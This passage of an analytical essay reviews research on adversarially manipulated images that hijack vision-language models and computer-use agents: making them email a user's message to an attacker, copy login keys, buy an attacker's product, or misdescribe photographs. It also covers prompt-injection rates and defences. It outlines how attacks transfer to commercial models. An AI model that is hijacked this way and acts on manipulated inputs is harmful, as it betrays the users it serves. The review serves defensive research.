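Those values of d and u are invented. The experiments on captions and slanted answers do not supply real ones, because Schlarmann and Hein, Bailey and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all measured what models produce. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which opinionated text from language models shifted people's views, but they leave to future work whether users find the answers to manipulated images plausible and persuasive, and whether a negative slant convinces people more than a positive one. To estimate d and u, researchers would have to show people the manipulated pictures with the answers and record who becomes suspicious and who follows the advice. They would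 also need a control group with the original pictures, because people also distrust correct answers.

### Sending the user's message to a stranger

Many assistants can use tools. The model writes a command in a fixed format, and software carries it out, for instance by sending an email. Refusal training cannot forbid all such commands, because the assistant could not use its tools without them. A command to send an email is harmful when the user didn't ask for it and the recipient is a thief.

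In the second test in *Image Hijacks*, at ε = 4/255, 80% of the model's replies were valid commands to email the user's complete message to the attacker. The user might have asked for help with anything, and the message might have contained private details. The assistant was hypothetical, so the model wrote these commands but no software carried them out.

Bailey and colleagues also built images to jailbreak the same model, which allows a rough comparison between text that safety training is meant to prevent and text that it doesn't cover. At 4/255, the jailbreak worked in 76% of cases, the email command in 80% and the link in 94%. At 8/255, the figures were 92%, 73% and 99%. The jailbreak did not lag well behind, so safety training doesn't seem to have made forbidden answers much harder to force. However, the tests weren't equally strict, because the email and the link had to be exactly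 right, while a jailbreak counted if the model made a reasonable effort to comply.

The gap between images and text was far larger. When the researchers replaced the image with an optimised string of 32 text tokens, they jailbroke the model in 82% of cases, but they made it output the link in only 13.5% and never obtained a valid email command. A developer who considered only text attacks might have concluded that the model's tool use was safe.

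The attack was harder when the attacker controlled only part of the image. A square in a fixed position that covered 7% of the image made the model produce the link in 95% of cases but the email command in only 4%. If the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half of the image before the link worked reliably, and at that size the email command never did. This matters for software that works from screenshots, where an attacker usually controls one picture among many and can't be sure where it will appear.

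### Agents that click and type

Agents turn the model's output into clicks, keystrokes and commands, often without a person checking each step. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested whether one manipulated picture on the screen could take over such an agent. They used Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models to operate a Windows computer and placed the picture, which covered about a seventh of the screen, in either the desktop wallpaper or a social media post. The picture was designed to make the agent either run a program that exhausted the computer's memory or open a pornographic website, which could get an employee fired.

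The researchers tested the picture on tasks and screen layouts they had not used to build it. Every attempt succeeded when the model always picked the most likely token, and between 75% and 90% succeeded when it sampled more freely. The attack was less reliable when the agent came across the post mid-task. On new screens, with the most likely token picked at each step, the agent then produced the attacker's program in 67% of cases for the memory target and 42% for the website.

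Aichberger and colleagues also come closest to the comparison missing from Schlarmann and Hein's work. They built one picture to attack three Llama models together. One model had only been pretrained, and the other two were instruction-tuned, which includes safety training. The picture made each model output the attacker's program at least nine times in ten, so instruction tuning did not prevent the attack. But because they searched against all three models at once, it is unclear from this result whether the tuned models needed a larger change to the picture or a longer search than the pretrained one. The picture also failed on a fourth Llama model that the search had not included.

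These success rates measure how often the attacker's program appears in the model's output. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such output leads to real damage, using 600 cases on five open models. In each case, a user asked for something harmless, such as a note about a web page, and the page contained a manipulated picture with changes of up to about 32/255. The attacker's aims included copying the user's private login key, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a network service.

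| Stage reached | Cases out of 600 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the attacker's text | 507 | 84.5% |
| The software accepted it as the intended action | 282 | 47.0% |
| The computer's files, settings or services changed as intended | 122 | 20.3% |

Roughly half of the attacks failed at each of the two later steps. Some models added explanations that the software couldn't interpret as a command, and others clicked in the wrong place or went back to the user's task. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the attacker's text in every case but never did damage, while Qwen3.5-4B did damage in 55.8% of cases. The models' mistakes, rather than safety training, seem to have protected users, and a more capable agent may make fewer mistakes.

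Liu and colleagues also found that the attack depended on the picture's exact position. The picture produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 trials at its intended position, but in none of the 96 trials at eight nearby positions. The method would therefore fail for an attacker who can't predict the page's layout.

In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file into the attacker's folder, and then went back to the software installation the user had requested. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would not have noticed the attack.

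### Buying the wrong guitar

Unlike copying a login key while installing software, clicking on one product instead of another is not unusual. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that steer such clicks in agents that shop, book rooms and choose tutors or babysitters. The attacker controls a single product or profile photograph and wants the agent to choose that listing.

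The researchers ran 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop, swapping the photograph only in their own browser so that no real customer saw the manipulated version. They included only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different listing when the photograph was clean, so every success was a change caused by the manipulation. At ε = 16/255, the agents clicked the attacker's listing in 91.9% of tasks on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier method. The researchers let one of the agents continue to the end of the task, and in 86.9% of runs it bought the attacker's product, booked the attacker's room or chose the attacker's provider.

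Unlike the picture in *AgentHijack*, these photographs still worked when the page changed. In three of the four kinds of service, moving the listing or changing its neighbours lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points. Rewording the user's request had about the same effect. A shopper looking for a guitar would usually get the attacker's, but the agents rarely picked the listing when it had nothing to do with the request, which makes the manipulation harder to discover.

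Manipulated photographs worked less often when the changes to their pixels were smaller or when they filled less of the screen. On shopping tasks, success fell from 93.8% to 73.2% when the limit on pixel changes dropped from 16/255 to 8/255. In a separate test, it fell from 97.4% when the photograph filled a tenth of the screen to 62.8% when it filled a fiftieth. The photographs worked 81% to 94% of the time on models closely related to the one the researchers had used to build them, but only 4.5% to 24% of the time on models from other families.

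Han and colleagues also tested three existing safeguards for agents, and the results are the most direct evidence for premise 4. WebGuard, which rates how risky an action is before the agent carries it out, left the attack's success rate unchanged at 91.9%. This is to be expected, since the user asked the agent to buy a guitar, and buying the wrong guitar is no riskier than buying the right one. A detector for malicious instructions in the page's text lowered the rate only to 86.5%, because the text contained no such instructions. A check that compared captions of the pictures with the agent's reading of them lowered it to 90.5%.

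Giving every item on the page a random label stopped most attacks, cutting their success rate on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%. But the labels also disrupted the agents, which then completed only 15.9% of the tasks they had always completed before.

The large difference between 91.9% here and 20.3% in *AgentHijack* has several causes, including better-designed attacks and a difference in what the attackers want the agent to do. In *AgentHijack* the agent has to abandon its task, open a terminal and type an exact command, while here it only has to do its task slightly wrong. An attack is harder for the software or a safety rule to catch when its aim is close to what the user asked for.

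This also limits a remedy that Sun and colleagues recommend. They point out that agents can cause harm even when each component has strong safety properties, and they propose restricting what an agent may do. A shopping agent without access to a terminal can't copy a login key, and one that must ask before sending email can't leak a message without the user's knowledge. These are good precautions, but a shopping agent has to be able to buy things, so such restrictions can't prevent it from buying the wrong item. The user could approve each purchase, but would then have to compare the listings, which the agent was meant to do.

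### What developers' own tests cover

Han and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Aichberger and colleagues attacked open models, most of them small. Developers of larger systems publish their own figures on prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model processes, such as hidden text on a web page.

Injection success rates vary greatly with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful injections in 200 attempts against a coding agent. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts, so the model must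 have been much easier to fool in some situations than in others.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic reports that this resistance improved more than anything else in its agent tests of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate for scenarios of that kind is therefore probably below about 2.3%. The Decoder also reports that in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

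This progress counts against any claim that training cannot protect honest users from third parties. Resisting an injected instruction, as in the email example, differs from refusing a harmful request because the model has to recognise that the instruction did not come from the user, even if it would be harmless coming from someone else.

But it may not carry over to manipulated images. An image that makes a guitar look like the best match contains no instruction for the model to recognise and ignore. The published rates also don't isolate this kind of attack, because Anthropic groups them by whether the agent was coding, using a computer or browsing. For its browser extension, Anthropic describes an automated attacker that tries and combines many injection techniques known to work. This differs from following a gradient through the model to find the worst image. Anthropic is in a better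 position than any outsider to run that second kind of test because it has the weights.

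## Whether manipulated images work on commercial models

Premise 5 is that all this holds for the models people use. Most people who ask a chatbot about a picture use a commercial model that runs on its developer's servers, so an attacker doesn't have its weights and has to rely on images made using open models also working on it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that images made to produce toxic output transferred to some extent between small open models, but they didn't test any commercial ones.

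### Why transfer is possible

To make a commercial model misdescribe a photograph, an attacker can leave the language model out of the search altogether. They choose a second picture, the target, and change the photograph until several open vision encoders produce similar output for both. If f₁ to f_M are the encoders, x_t is the target and x′ is the manipulated photograph, the search minimises

Σ [1 − cos(f_m(x′), f_m(x_t))], summed over the encoders, with no pixel value more than ε from the original

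where cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula contains no question and no answer.

Encoders largely agree about which pictures are alike, even though they represent them differently. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used three versions of CLIP that divide the same picture into 196, 49 and 256 patches and describe it with vectors of 512, 512 and 1,024 numbers. (This Yuan is not the OpenAI researcher whose team studied refusals.) A number in one vector has no counterpart in another, but any encoder good enough for a chatbot has to give two photographs of fire hydrants similar vectors, and a photograph of a kite a different one. A change of pixels that makes a kite's vector more like a fire hydrant's in one encoder may only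 exploit a quirk of that encoder. If the change works in several encoders at once, it has probably affected features that other encoders respond to as well, so the altered image may also fool an encoder that wasn't used to make it.

The results fit this explanation. When Yuan and colleagues used a single CLIP encoder in the search, their attack succeeded in 6% of cases on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. With three, the rates were 45%, 77% and 51%. The images also worked on open models whose encoders are not versions of CLIP, including Qwen3-VL-8B (81%), but much less often on Gemma 3 (28%). So encoders do agree, but to varying degrees. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) compared ten encoders on one picture and found that they focused on quite different parts of it.

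A basic search makes little use of this agreement. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary projected gradient descent with other methods, using pixel changes of at most 2/255. The images it produced stopped one version of CLIP from ranking the right caption first in 70% of the cases it had previously got right. On three other models, the same images did so in 2% to 6% of cases. The stronger attacks of 2026 allow larger changes and are designed to keep the search from relying on quirks, for example by randomly cropping the picture or varying its brightness and colour balance at every step, so that only changes that still work under these variations accumulate.

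### Jailbreak images that failed to transfer

The main evidence against premise 5 comes from Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used more than 40 open models, 18 of them new, to search for images that would make a model give useful answers to harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus scored the replies.

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 of the models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on the model it was built for in fewer than 500 steps, and attacks took about as long whether or not the underlying language model had been safety trained. This broader comparison, like the one between MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, found no clear benefit from safety training. However, they acknowledge that adding vision had probably erased part of that training.

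The images failed on almost every other model, even on models with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Images made to attack eight models at once also failed on other models. The researchers tried this with three different groups of eight, and each time the image broke all eight models in the group and none outside it. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one.

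The researchers found partial transfer only between near-copies of a model. When they trained further models from the same starting weights, on the same data plus some extra, an image built for the original model raised these models' score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. An image built for a model after one pass through its training data also had some effect on later versions of that model, but after three passes it raised the score only from 30% to about 40%. An image built to attack eight near-copies together brought the score on a ninth close to the maximum. That attack requires many near-copies of the target model, which outsiders don't have for a commercial one.

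Schaeffer and colleagues infer from one failure that the way the encoder's output enters the language model strongly affects whether images transfer. Two models started from identical weights, but the developers of one trained the connection between encoder and language model by itself before training the two together. No image transferred between the models, even when the search included more near-copies.

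They also suggest that the search has too much freedom. A text attack that picks 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 possible strings. The number of possible 512 by 512 pixel images has around 1.9 million digits. If a huge number of images break any given model, the one the search finds is unlikely to break a different model too, and even using eight models in the search may not narrow the choice enough.

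The requests in these experiments were harmful, but attacks that could affect honest users have also failed to transfer. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Bailey and colleagues tried to build images against two models together for purposes other than jailbreaking, and could not get them to work on other models. The picture that took over agents based on three Llama models failed on a fourth. Safety training is unlikely to have stopped these images, since a link to a website breaks no refusal rule.

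### Making commercial models describe a different scene

The 2026 studies of false descriptions had very different results. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of photographs and changed the first picture in each pair by at most 16/255 so that it would pass for the second. A commercial model then described the manipulated picture in up to 25 words, and also described the second picture. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

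In tests in August 2026, the attack succeeded in an average of 66.7% of cases across five models: 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% on GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average across six slightly older models was 75.0%. The search didn't use any of these models.

Two studies from May 2026 used the same limit of 16/255, the same judge and the same threshold. Yuan and colleagues averaged a 60% success rate over six commercial models. Wang, Ma and colleagues averaged 75% in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026). In October, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported success rates of up to 97% at the same limit, but they counted any score of 0.3 or more as a success.

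The threshold makes an enormous difference. The table gives average success rates in percent for the attack that each study proposes.

| Study | Commercial models | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 60 | 42 |
| Wang and colleagues | Six, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 | – | 75 | 48 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84 | 53 | 32 |

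Wang and colleagues' average falls to 31% at a threshold of 0.8, and Yuan and colleagues' average falls to 7% at 0.9. If the scores behind the 66.7% figure are distributed like Wang and colleagues' scores, only about 43% of the attacks on the five newest models would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Under the judge's instructions, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means the descriptions are related but not very similar. From 0.5 to 0.7, they share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details, and from 0.7 the core meaning agrees. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable test of whether the model got the subject wrong in the way the attacker wanted, but a poor test of whether it named a particular product.

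Chance matches are rare at a threshold of 0.5. Yuan and colleagues also tried four weaker attacks, which serve as a rough control because they left most descriptions unrelated to the target. At 0.5, these attacks scored 0% or 1% on the commercial models. At 0.3, they scored up to 9% on those models and 54% to 68% on the open model Gemma 3, close to the best new attack's 77%. A threshold of 0.3 therefore barely distinguishes successful attacks from chance matches on Gemma 3.

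However, a strict threshold may reject many descriptions that people would accept as matching the attacker's target. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three people judge 300 descriptions, and the majority verdict agreed with the judge's verdict at the lower threshold of 0.3 in 93.7% of cases.

The studies agree well where they overlap, except on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of them tested M-Attack, an attack from 2025, on GPT-5.4 at a threshold of 0.5 and found success rates of 21.9%, 23.4% and 23.0%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a threshold of 0.3, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a success rate of 9% for M-Attack, while Yuan and colleagues report 77%. Jia and colleagues found 42.5% at the harder threshold of 0.5, almost the same rate as Yuan and colleagues found at that threshold. Something in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's set-up probably weakened the attacks on Claude, so their conclusion that Claude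 is unusually robust deserves little weight.

Small samples can also mislead, so the studies with 1,000 pairs are the better guide. On the 100 pairs that Jia and colleagues used to choose their settings, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on the six older models, ten percentage points more than on the full 1,000.

### How large the change has to be

A limit of 16/255 on the change to each pixel is four times the 4/255 limit at which Bailey and colleagues forced a safety-trained open model to output a link in 94% of cases. Yuan and colleagues varied the limit and averaged the results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

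| ε | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found the same pattern at their easier threshold. With changes of at most 4/255, their strongest attack succeeded in 26% of cases on GPT-5, 11% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives users some protection, because attackers then have to make changes that an attentive person is more likely to see.

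The protection is weaker than the 4% average over random pairs suggests, because an attacker can test many images and post only one that works. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 would succeed is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. Yuan and colleagues needed three hours on four graphics processors for 1,000 images, so 50 would take about nine minutes. The true probability could be a good deal lower, because attempts with the same target are probably not independent and the attacker may need a particular photograph.

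JPEG compression did little to weaken Yuan and colleagues' manipulated images. When the images were saved at quality 75, their success rates were 48% on GPT-5.4, 80% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% on Gemini 3 Flash, about the same as before compression. But Kim and colleagues' images, which made open models abusive, lost nearly all of that effect under milder compression.

### Why false descriptions transfer and dictated words do not

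To force a sentence, the search has to raise the probability of particular tokens, which depends on the encoder, the connection and the language model together. Even a different order of training stopped transfer. But a false description only requires the search to change the encoder's output, because the commercial model's own connection and language model then turn that output into a fluent description of the wrong thing.

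A search for a false description also has a target that works on every competent model, because the target photograph itself produces that description. The search moves the original image toward this photograph, which all encoders already interpret in the same way, and stops at the limit ε. This would explain why success climbs so steadily as the limit grows. No ordinary photograph makes every model explain how to build a bomb or recite a chosen web address, so a search for such an effect can go in a different direction for each model.

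This explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it is indirect. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test false descriptions, and they say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks. The choice of goal is also not enough on its own. AnyAttack, an earlier method that also aims at a target picture, succeeded in only 0.6% of cases on the six older commercial models that Jia and colleagues tested. Much of the progress since then came from better searches. For example, when Jia and colleagues stopped varying brightness and colour balance during the search, success on their 100 pairs fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Researchers have worked hard on making false descriptions transfer, and a similar effort might make jailbreaks transfer better.

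Premise 5 therefore holds for one kind of harm, since a third party can make current commercial models misdescribe a photograph. It remains unproven for the others, since these experiments provide no evidence that a third party could make those models insult a user, output a chosen link or send an email.

### What a false description can do to an honest user

A manipulated image often wouldn't mislead a user who looked at it. In one example from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, a model receives a manipulated picture of a bird on the water and describes a rusty, partly submerged metal object. Anyone who looked at the picture would know that the model was wrong.

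Manipulated images are dangerous when nobody checks, or can check, the model's answer against the picture, as with blind users, shopping agents and people asking about an unfamiliar pill. A false identification could lead to an overdose or a bad purchase.

Yuan and colleagues paired their photographs at random, so a typical attack turns a bird into a vehicle, and the 66.7% does not measure how often an attacker could make a model mistake one medicine for another. Two boxes of tablets look much more alike than a bird and a vehicle, which should make the attack easier. But the attacker also needs the model to name a specific wrong medicine, and the judge is instructed to ignore fine details, so a description that said only "a box of tablets" could pass at 0.5. A separate keyword count suggests that some detail is usually lost. Descriptions by the study's three main models contained at least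 one of the target's main nouns in 73% to 92% of cases, but all of those nouns in only 20% to 28%.

In these tests, Yuan and colleagues used only the request "Describe this image", leaving specific questions and longer conversations to future work. The manipulation should also affect answers to other questions about the picture, since it changes the encoder's output. Turning on reasoning mode made little difference. GPT-5.4 was fooled in 46% of cases with reasoning and 45% without it, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 74% with reasoning and 77% without it.

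The attacker also has little control over wording, so they can't get a slanted opinion or an exact command unless some picture would naturally produce it. Using a picture of a sign with a web address on it to get around this would probably work badly, because exact details rarely survive the transfer, and Yuan and colleagues say their method is not designed for images full of text.

### Do newer models resist better?

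Premise 5 would soon be out of date if each new generation of models were harder to fool, so the table compares older and newer models from the same developer. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the last three from Jia and colleagues. "Earlier attack" means M-Attack in the first three rows and its successor, M-Attack-v2, in the last three. All figures are success rates in percent at a threshold of 0.5.

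| Older → newer model | Earlier attack | The study's own attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.4 | 68.1 → 23.0 | 92.5 → 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 → Gemini 3.1 | 44.2 → 27.9 | 81.3 → 70.2 |
| Claude 4.6 → Claude 4.7 | 44.2 → 52.7 | 69.2 → 76.5 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.4 → 32.3 | 69.6 → 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 52.5 → 55.3 | 77.6 → 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Opus 5 | 72.3 → 66.9 | 82.2 → 75.6 |

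OpenAI's models became much harder to fool between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Google's and Anthropic's became harder to fool with some updates and easier with others. Both attacks show the same direction of change in every row, so these changes are unlikely to be noise from a single method.

Attacks have improved too, offsetting much of the gain. M-Attack fooled GPT-4o in 68% of cases and GPT-5.4 in only 23%, but the attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 fooled GPT-5.4 in 61%. A developer who had tested GPT-5.4 only with M-Attack would have greatly overestimated its resistance.

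A lower transfer rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more robust. The attackers built their images largely on versions of CLIP, so they will succeed less often if a developer switches to an encoder that has less in common with CLIP, even if the new encoder is just as fragile. Almost no images transferred between the open models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, yet an attacker with access to the weights succeeded against every model within 500 steps. Outsiders can't run that test on a commercial model. The August 2026 results also don't show how models released since then would fare.

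## Safety training that includes manipulated images

Premise 6 is that current safety training does not fix models' vulnerability to manipulated images. A developer could reply that the models in these experiments failed only because nobody had trained them on such images. Zong and colleagues got LLaVA to refuse harmful requests about pictures by training it on only a small set of them. If manipulated images are just another kind of input missing from the training data, developers can add them.

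Researchers have tried including manipulated images in safety training, as well as three remedies that might work without them. Most of the tests used harmful requests, so how far the results apply to honest users depends on what each remedy changes in the model.

### Preference training against the worst image

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on preference ratings without a separate reward model. Each example has an input x (an image and a request), a preferred answer Y₊ and a rejected answer Y₋. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. Let

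m(f, x) = log f(Y₊ | x) − log f(Y₋ | x)

be the margin by which a model f favours the preferred answer. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and adjusts the weights θ of the other copy to minimise

−log σ(β · [m(f_θ, x) − m(f_ref, x)])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. At the start the two margins are equal and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the margin grows by log 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.

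Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, built an attack into this procedure. For each harmful request, a gradient search finds the small change δ* to the image that makes the rejected answer most probable. The researchers first train the reference to refuse even with the changed image, mixing in ordinary examples so that it stays useful. Then they train the model itself with the loss

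−log σ(β · [m(f_θ, x + δ*) − m(f_ref, x)])

The method applies worst-case training to refusals by giving the model the manipulated image and the reference model the clean one. Lowering the loss requires the model to favour refusal under attack more strongly than the reference model does without an attack.

They trained with 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 ordinary examples, then tested two white-box attacks on 200 harmful requests. One attack uses the same image for every request, as Qi and colleagues did in 2023, and the other builds a new image for each. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

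| Safety training added | LLaVA-1.5-7B: one image | new image each time | LLaVA-1.6-7B: one image | new image each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 84.0 | 33.5 | 48.5 |
| Example answers | 19.0 | 76.0 | 6.5 | 22.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 12.0 | 33.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Adversary-Aware DPO | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These results support the developer's reply. Fine-tuning on example answers barely protected LLaVA-1.5 against images built for each request, while training on manipulated images stopped almost all of those attacks. The full method also differs from ordinary DPO in its reference model and some settings, but Weng and colleagues tested a version that changes only the images in the loss. That change alone cut the attack success rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

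The search can alter the model's internal state instead of the pixels. This worked nearly as well on LLaVA-1.5 with the full method (2.0%), but without the specially trained reference model it was hardly better than ordinary DPO (31.5%). Other teams have reported similar success against jailbreaks. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) adds the worst-case noise to token embeddings, and *E²AT* (2025) trains the connection between encoder and language model together with the language model.

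The results are less helpful for honest users than they look. In Adversary-Aware DPO, every manipulated image in the training data comes with a harmful request, and every harmless request comes with an untouched image, so the model never has to answer a harmless question about a manipulated image during training. Weng and colleagues also plotted the model's internal states and found that attacks moved the states for harmful requests toward those for harmless ones, while their training moved them back. The model had apparently learned to recognise a harmful request despite the image, which doesn't help when the request is harmless.

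### Interrupting harmful text from inside

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used a method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal states a model passes through when it produces a harmful answer. They did not train on manipulated images. They expected these states to be similar each time, even though an attacker can get a harmful answer with countless inputs.

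Let r(x) be the original model's internal vector at some layer for a text x, and r′(x) the vector in the copy under training. The loss has two parts:

- for harmful texts, max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x)))
- for ordinary texts, ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖

The first part reaches zero when the new vector is at right angles to the old one. Later layers then no longer receive the information needed to continue the harmful text, so the model refuses or produces gibberish. The second part keeps everything else unchanged. Training starts with all the weight on the first part and ends with equal weight on both.

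For text models that already refused well, Zou and colleagues deleted the harmful requests from the training texts and kept only the harmful answers. This comes closer to withholding than refusal training does, because the model learns to break off harmful text whatever came before it. If a manipulated image made such a model start insulting someone who had asked about a landmark, the model might still break off. The vision-language version is harder to interpret because its added picture examples contained both harmful requests and harmful answers, and the training disrupted the model's internal states for both. Its success could therefore come from recognising the request.

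The researchers tested that version, based on LLaVA-NeXT, with 133 harmful requests about pictures. The white-box attack changed pixel values by up to 32/255 to make the model start with an agreeable reply. They checked the answers by hand.

| Model | Complied with clean image | Complied with manipulated image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| Original with a written safety instruction | 12.0% | 96.2% |
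| With circuit breakers | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The written instruction looked like a good safeguard when images were unmanipulated, but it was useless against manipulated ones. Circuit breakers held up far better, but this attack was poorly suited to defeating them. It only tried to make the model begin its response agreeably, and circuit breakers are designed to stop a model after it has begun a bad response.

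Later attacks on the text models were much more successful. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated a test in which the attacker directly optimises the vectors that enter the language model. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% on two models. Schwinn and Geisler raised these to 57.2% and 51.7% by using a better optimiser and starting from a sensible sentence. When they also sampled 20 answers during each attack and counted an attack as successful if any answer was harmful, the rate was 100% for both models.

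They consider this attack unrealistically strong against commercial models, since outsiders can't feed vectors into them. It resembles an image attack more than a text attack because the vectors need not match any word. But an image attacker must go through the encoder and stay within the limit ε, so the 100% is an upper bound on what images could do. More realistic attacks also expose the weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports 100% success against circuit breakers with prompts found by reinforcement learning, and *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) found that circuit breakers trained on text gave some protection against images until the attack became more flexible. The 14.3% probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

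### A protective border around every picture

Developers can also defend a model by optimising pixels, as attackers do to manipulate it. *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimised border of pixels that goes around every picture before the model receives it. The software shrinks the picture to make room for the border, which is 30 pixels wide. The model's weights stay the same.

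To train the border, the researchers first computed the average internal vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The projection of a new request's internal vector onto this direction gives a harmfulness score s(x). The border's pixels then minimise

- max(0, μ₊ − s(x)) for harmful requests
- max(0, s(x) − μ₋) for harmless requests

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average scores of the two groups before training. A smaller term rewards the right answer. In effect, the border makes harmful requests register as more harmful and harmless ones as more harmless.

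With the border and a written safety instruction, LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted 84.2% of requests in which the picture spelled out the harmful part, up from 43.0% with no defence. Those pictures were not manipulated in the sense used here, and Zhang and colleagues designed the border for attackers without access to the weights. As a stress test, they optimised images for 100 harmful requests and kept the written instruction in place. The model resisted 93% of these requests with the trained border and 81% with a border of random pixels, so training the border added 12 percentage points.

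An honest user's question would normally count as harmless, and the border would make the model more likely to treat it as harmless. Nothing in the border's training helps the model detect that the picture has been manipulated.

### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes the o1 models harder to attack, without training them on the attacks. In one test, an honest user asked a factual question and the model consulted a web page with planted instructions to answer "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

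The image test used Attack-Bard, a collection of photographs altered by up to 16/255 to mislead Google's Bard. OpenAI's o1 had to choose the right label for each picture, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Labeling a picture is an innocent request, so the result applies directly to honest users, and it is disappointing. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that more reasoning lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. More reasoning also improved accuracy on the unaltered photographs, so part of this small gain may come from better recognition in general. The images were also not designed to mislead o1.

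An instruction planted in a web page reaches the model intact, and with more thought the model can work out that it did not come from the user. A manipulated photograph, however, misleads the vision encoder before the reasoning starts. McDonald and colleagues give the example of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The ordinary InternVL 3.5 model reasoned that there was no snout and answered wrongly. After the researchers trained its encoder to resist manipulation, the model mentioned the snout 28 times and answered correctly.

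The researchers propose that reasoning helps against manipulated images only if the model is already fairly robust to them. The best evidence comes from InternVL, where thousands of tokens of reasoning produced a significant gain on Attack-Bard only with the more robust encoder. Their comparison of LLaVA models is less convincing. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points in the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 and by 9.5 points in FARE, a version with a more robust encoder. They count only the second gain as significant, but the difference between the two gains amounts to six of the 200 photographs. Reasoning mode made little difference when Yuan and colleagues tested commercial models.

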